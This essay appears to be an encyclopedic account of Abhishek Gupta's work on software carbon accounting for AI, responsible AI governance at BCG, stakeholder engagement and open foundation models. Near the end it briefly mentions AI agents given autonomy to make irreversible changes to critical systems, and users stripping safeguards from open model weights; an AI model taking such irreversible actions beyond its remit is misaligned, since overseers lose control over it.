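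A long-term power purchase agreement, by contrast, can help pay for a new wind or solar farm. Patterson proposes counting clean power only if the company buys it on the same local grid and for the same hour as its electricity use. For 2023, emissions from Google's electricity come to 366 grams per kilowatt-hour by location, 135 under standard market-based rules and 212 under hourly matching.

SCI allows only the first of these and excludes power purchase agreements along with carbon offsets. This prevents companies from improving their score by buying cheap certificates. But a contract that gets a new wind farm built changes emissions, so a strictly consequentialist method should count it. The exclusion is easier to defend as a way to keep engineers focused on software than as a full account of what a company does to reduce emissions.

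### Extending the score to AI

The foundation began adapting the standard to AI in late 2024, after Gupta's death. According to the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, experts from more than 20 organizations took part in workshops in early 2025, and the foundation ratified SCI for AI that December under Richardson and Navveen Balani of Accenture. The specification is separate from the ISO standard, and as of summer 2026 the foundation planned to submit it to ISO later that year.

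SCI for AI keeps the formula but defines two scores. The provider score covers preparing data and building, training and deploying a model. The consumer score covers inference (running the trained model to answer requests) and the related storage and monitoring. The specification also narrows the choice of functional unit. Consumer scores are per token (a word or piece of a word) for language models, per image for image generators and per completed workflow for AI agents. Providers choose arithmetic operations, training tokens or parameters as their unit.

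Common units make comparison easier, but they bring back the problem with rates. A model that emits half as much per token but needs ten times as many tokens to reason through a question gets a better score, even though it emits five times as much per answer. For providers, a model with twice the parameters and 1.5 times the training emissions gets a better score, 25% lower per parameter, although Gupta's Gradient essay had urged developers to prefer smaller models.

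Training is harder to account for than inference because it happens once and serves every later request. The foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) proposed treating training emissions like those from manufacturing hardware and spreading them over later use. Under the report's test for the new standard, two teams working separately from the published text should reach comparable figures for the same system.

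Bashir and colleagues argue that SCI for AI still leaves the boundary and the model's expected lifetime to whoever does the calculation. Their main example is BLOOM, an open language model. Its training emitted 24.7 tonnes if one counts only the electricity the chips used for computation in the final run. The total rises to 39.3 tonnes after adding idle servers and shared infrastructure, 50.5 with hardware manufacturing, and 123.8 with earlier experiments and failed runs. They multiply this fivefold range by a twofold range in how long models stay in service and a 6- to 25-fold range between requests, and conclude that two honest reports could differ by more than a hundredfold.

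The product of those ranges is 60 to 250, but part of it reflects real differences between short and long requests rather than accounting choices. The fivefold gap for BLOOM is more reliable, though how much it matters depends on how heavily a model is used. With the narrow boundary, Bashir and colleagues estimate that training accounts for 94% of a large model's emissions per request at 10 million requests a day, but 6% at 2.5 billion.

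A simpler obstacle for users of AI services is missing data. Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens spent the summer of 2026 applying the specification to their own systems. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp* reports that one of the organizations knew how much data moved through its software but not how much power the hardware used, because someone else owned the hardware.

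A before-and-after comparison can avoid some of this. In *Saving the World From AI... with AI!*, Gravelle applied the specification to his own tool, which shortens the text sent to coding assistants. He didn't know the energy used per token, but it cancels out in the ratio of the result with the tool to the result without it. He calculated a reduction of 15 to 25% per task. The calculation assumes that energy rises in proportion to input tokens, and it can't give the actual emissions.

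### Company figures per prompt

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but only for regulators. Most public information about the largest services comes from voluntary statements. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) presents Google's figures and describes those of OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company. All three sets of figures date from 2025, before the foundation ratified SCI for AI.

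| Company | Published figure | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.34 watt-hours | Average ChatGPT prompt | None given |
| Mistral | 1.14 g CO2-equivalent | 400-token answer | Life-cycle assessment with outside experts |
| Google | 0.24 watt-hours; 0.03 g CO2-equivalent | Median Gemini text prompt | Measured energy, market-based emissions, no training |

Laurent (2026), in *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?*, gives Google's figure as 0.03 grams. That figure is for the median prompt, which long and demanding requests barely affect, while OpenAI's is for an average prompt, which such requests pull upwards. Mistral's is for an answer of fixed length, so the table does not show that its model is 38 times dirtier than Google's.

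Google's energy measurement is the most detailed of the three and fits SCI fairly well. It includes processors, memory, cooling and machines kept idle for busy periods. A narrower method that counts mainly the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt, compared with 0.24. The carbon figure doesn't fit SCI, because Google reduces it to reflect its purchases of clean power. At Google's 2023 location-based intensity of 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, the prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times the published amount, without counting the hardware's embodied emissions.

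Google also reported that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Whether the service's total energy use fell depends on how many prompts people sent and how demanding those prompts were.

In September 2026, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* reported that no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released estimates that month. It measured open models on known hardware and matched closed models to open ones with similar performance. By its estimates, the choice of model can change the energy used for a task more than 30-fold, and a typical session with an AI agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. The group calibrated its method against the few company disclosures, so its estimates aren't an independent check on them. But the gap between chats and agents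 is so large that a 2025 figure for a median text prompt is a poor guide to the emissions from a company's coding agents.

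## Responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group, 2022–2024

Gupta left Microsoft for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in 2022, probably between March and September. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's February report and the description of a March podcast episode, Important, Not Important's *Abhishek vs Terminator*, both list him at Microsoft. By September he had contributed to a study that BCG ran with a business magazine.

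At Microsoft, Gupta had helped review individual projects. At BCG, according to the firm's biography of him, he worked with its chief AI ethics officer, Steven Mills, to advise clients and build responsible AI programmes for whole organizations. BCG doesn't publish that client work, but an anonymous case on its website, which has no stated link to Gupta, shows what such a programme can include. The consultants sorted the client's AI systems into tiers by risk, decided who would govern them, wrote guidelines for users and developers, and built a framework for bias testing.

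The public can judge Gupta's work from these years only by his writing, nearly all of it done with colleagues. It deals less with engineers' tools than his Microsoft work did, and more with who in a company makes decisions about AI and whom they consult first.

### A survey of 1,093 executives

The September 2022 study, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), was a joint project of MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG. Gupta was one of its 16 contributors but not an author. The team surveyed 1,093 executives in 96 countries, at organizations with annual revenue above $100 million. According to BCG's summary, 84% thought responsible AI should be a priority for top management, but only 25% had a comprehensive programme.

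In the study, 52% of executives said that their organization had a responsible AI programme, but 79% of those described it as limited in scale or scope. That leaves about 11% of all the organizations with a programme that wasn't limited. The study also classed 16% of organizations as "Leaders" in responsible AI.

Organizations that treated responsible AI as box-ticking reported more AI failures than the Leaders. This may show that serious programmes prevent failures, but executives reported on both their programmes and their failures, and better-run companies may have fewer failures of every kind. BCG also had an interest in the result. In an interview for DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI*, Mills said the aim for 2022 was to bring its responsible AI services to "ever more clients across ever more industries".

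The figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months after the study came out. Companies have since had to govern tools that any employee can open in a browser. Gupta wrote about this problem in an August 2023 article for Tech Policy Press on "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.

### Who should lead

In the survey, 54% of executives named a lack of expertise and talent as an obstacle. Gupta and Mills argued in 2022 that whoever leads a company's responsible AI work needs technical skills.

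Gupta's earlier work suggests why he would think so. In the hypothetical hiring model, a leader who can't follow how the team calculated its fairness ratio has to trust the passing result, and wouldn't notice if a team under pressure adjusted the test until the model passed.

But the leader also has to decide whether a minimum ratio of 0.8 is acceptable. That depends on employment law, the company's values and what rejected applicants could reasonably complain about, so it can't be decided by statistics alone. Several experts made similar arguments in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue*. Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, eBay's chief AI officer, described a "pervasive misconception" that technology can resolve every concern about misuse. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute preferred a board on which business, technical, policy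 and legal staff share responsibility.

The survey lends that view some support. Leaders involved an average of 4.6 roles in their programmes, against 2.9 elsewhere, and were nearly three times as likely to have a responsible AI committee. Chief technology officers and other technical executives led 31% of programmes. These figures do not test Gupta and Mills's claim, because a job title is a poor measure of skill. For example, a lawyer who can question a fairness test would meet their requirement.

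At BCG, Mills held the ethics post in GAMMA, the firm's data science unit, while Michael Brent, who is responsible for implementing its internal programme, is a former philosophy professor who also worked in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, according to his BCG profile. The practitioners interviewed for *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) likewise all had interdisciplinary backgrounds. A 2025 paper from techUK, a British trade association, recommends investing equally in technical and governance skills, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary.

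The same paper recommends direct reporting lines to senior management and enough authority to influence development. This may matter more than the leader's training, because someone with excellent technical skills but no power to stop a release can do little except document the problem. Gupta told MIT Technology Review, in an article that Just Tech excerpts, that burnout was increasingly common in responsible AI teams.

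### A ladder for consulting stakeholders

In *Getting stakeholder engagement right in responsible AI*, a February 2023 article for the technology news site VentureBeat, Dardaman, Gupta and colleagues begin by observing that companies have consulted employees, customers and partners partly because those people knew things that managers needed. As AI systems supply more of that information, managers have less reason to consult them and may explain decisions only after making them.

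They adapted a ladder of public participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American housing policy analyst, published in 1969. Its eight rungs rank forms of participation by how much power they give to citizens. The table lists the rungs from the bottom up, with invented examples involving applicants to a company that uses the hiring model.

| Rung | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Tell applicants, misleadingly, that a person reads every CV |
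| Therapy | Offer rejected applicants a workshop on coping with rejection |
| Informing | Publish an explanation of how the model ranks CVs |
| Consultation | Survey applicants without promising to act on the answers |
| Placation | Put one applicant on an advisory panel that managers can ignore |
| Partnership | Agree the fairness threshold with applicants' representatives |
| Delegated power | Let those representatives block a release |
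| Citizen control | Let them run the system |

Arnstein considered the first two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation and the next three tokenism. She gave citizens a way to criticize officials. Dardaman and colleagues adapt the scale for business, asking managers to choose a rung for each stakeholder group. In *Stop Ignoring Your Stakeholders*, a shorter account of the model, they accept that leaders can't share power equally with everyone.

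The method has four steps. In the selection step, managers list the groups that a decision affects, including easily forgotten ones such as local communities and future employees, and pick a rung for each. Timing matters because people can shape a content moderation system much more easily before launch than once it is reviewing posts at superhuman speed.

Education means giving each group enough information to contribute and being honest about how much influence it will have. Dardaman and colleagues suggest that AI could help by writing short, tailored newsletters. In evaluation, managers challenge their own plan to find its weak points, for instance by asking whose views are missing. Integration means sorting the responses and turning them into a decision. It draws on both surveys, which reach many people, and conversations, which let people raise things nobody thought to ask about.

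The article's worked example is the Irish Citizens' Assembly, a group of randomly chosen citizens who advised on climate change and other national questions. Ireland's parliament founded it in 2016, although the article credits the British government. The organizers selected a group that resembled the population and briefed it, but they had little time for such complicated subjects. Integration was the hardest part, because the public sent in more submissions than the organizers could handle, and politicians then had to decide how much weight to give to unelected citizens. Even so, the assembly's report "shaped to a significant degree" the climate plan that Ireland published soon afterwards.

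The case shows that ordinary people can contribute usefully to a technical subject. It is a weaker guide for companies, because members of parliament can lose an election if they ignore the citizens they consult, while applicants to the company with the hiring model have no comparable power over it.

Dardaman and colleagues try to fill that gap with a business case: good engagement attracts talent, reassures investors and protects the company's reputation. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides a good test of what such motives achieve. The researchers surveyed 130 people who build AI commercially, interviewed ten of them, and compared the answers with 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations. Twenty-six of the organizations endorsed participation as a way to give affected people more say over decisions, making this one of the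 most common reasons in the guidance. Among the practitioners, 58% consulted stakeholders to understand their needs and 48% to make the product easier to use, but only 11% to give affected people more say.

Practitioners also consulted users more often than other people their systems affected. Typical users took part in 58% of projects. Thirty-two percent of practitioners said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% involved such people, and 4% involved the general public. For the hiring model, this would mean consulting recruiters but not applicants.

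Consultation also tended to come late, after a prototype existed. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives with the people who would use it or be affected by it. One recalled warning management about risks to a vulnerable group and hearing only concerns about bad press in return.

Most survey participants came from a paid online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold across the industry. The interviewees had volunteered and seemed unusually keen on consultation, which makes their accounts more worrying if anything. The findings suggest that the business case works mainly for people whose money the company wants. The selection step could still help, because it makes a manager write down the groups that a project would otherwise overlook, but it can't make the manager choose a high rung for them. In the survey, developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and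 lawyers (35%) most often decided whom to involve, well ahead of anyone responsible for ethics (14%).

### AI systems as members of a team

Gupta also held a fellowship on augmented collective intelligence at the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could alone. It is augmented when the group includes both people and AI systems, organized to combine their different strengths.

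The fellowship's outline, *Augmented Collective Intelligence (ACI)*, argues that companies are built for humans and treat machines only as tools. It predicts that within a decade mixed groups of humans and machines will be normal at the organizations that tackle the hardest problems. It also says early adopters could benefit from "winner-take-all dynamics", which is an odd argument from Gupta because his essay for The Gradient had criticized AI for concentrating power in a few rich organizations.

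In the short workshop paper *Augmented Collective Intelligence in Collaborative Ideation* (March 2023), Dardaman and Gupta proposed testing the idea by having people and large language models come up with ideas as peers in the same group. They noted that most experiments had studied one person working with one AI system, or groups made up entirely of people or entirely of machines.

The group would use Polis, an online tool in which participants respond to a question and vote on one another's responses. The software maps clusters of people who vote alike and shows which ideas have support across the clusters. Civic activists in Taiwan had used it to look for common ground on regulating Uber and found a shared concern for safety. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, more than 2,000 residents used it to discuss how to improve their city and agreed on most issues.

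One of the three difficulties Dardaman and Gupta saw was choosing topics. They wanted to begin with narrow tasks that experts can judge, such as planning a few weeks of software development, and work up to questions like a company's strategy. Before starting, they would predict which of the roles of suggester, synthesizer and fact-checker people and AI would take, and then record how the roles changed as the tasks got harder.

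The researchers could also choose the group's members, varying its size, its ratio of people to machines and the models it included. They could conceal that some members were chatbots, to see whether people trust a machine too much or too little when they know what it is. The paper doesn't say how they would obtain consent from the participants they deceived.

Dardaman and Gupta warned that several copies of one model might add little because they have the same blind spots. The problem could be worse in Polis, where ten copies that vote almost identically in a discussion with ten people would look like a large, united body of opinion. The votes in Taiwan and Bowling Green mattered because the voters had to live with the outcome, which a chatbot doesn't have to do.

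The last difficulty was evaluation. Experts could grade the simple tasks, and members could rate one another's contributions, but the harder topics would require new measures. Dardaman and Gupta reported no results, so the paper is best read as a research plan.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations fell short when the task was to make a decision but did better when it was to create something, which is encouraging for a plan about generating ideas. However, the experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

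*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) came closer to the proposed design. In the experiment, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. In that sense the AI stood in for a colleague, although a person still directed it and it had no vote. The result also supports the warning behind the stakeholder ladder, since a manager who can replace a colleague's input with a chatbot's has one less reason to consult them.

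The fellowship's outline also looked forward to giving machines more power to decide and act, but BCG has since become more cautious about this. Its *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) warns that companies may give a successful AI agent more autonomy without a full review, even when the agent is connected to their most important systems and can make irreversible changes.

### Open models and the United Nations fellowship

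Gupta and Dardaman helped write *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and open-sourcing it usually means publishing its weights, the numbers set during training. The paper has more than twenty authors, so Gupta's share of the argument is impossible to identify, but he presented the subject himself in *Open sourcing highly capable foundation models*, a 2024 talk at a European conference for open-source AI developers.

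Seger and colleagues accept that open-sourcing has done far more good than harm for most software. It lets outsiders inspect a system and build on it. But a developer can't recall published weights, and users can strip out a model's safeguards. The paper therefore recommends against open-sourcing some highly capable models, at least initially, if the risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Developers should instead seek those benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers access.

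The main objection is that there is too little evidence. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that what matters is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that existing research seldom measured it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to restrict the models of 2023, but it is less decisive against Seger and colleagues, whose recommendation concerns more capable future models, for which nobody could yet have measured the marginal risk.

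The recommendation is also in some tension with Gupta's Gradient essay. The paper treats decentralized control as worth preserving, but a developer that keeps its weights private gives up some of it.

Gupta was also a fellow of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Software Freedom Conservancy's 2024 *Speaker* page calls him a senior fellow working on national security and technology. UNIDIR's biography must also date from 2024, since it describes the SCI as already an ISO standard. It says he was a technical expert in the AI Safety Institute Consortium of NIST, the US standards agency, but lists no publications from the fellowship.
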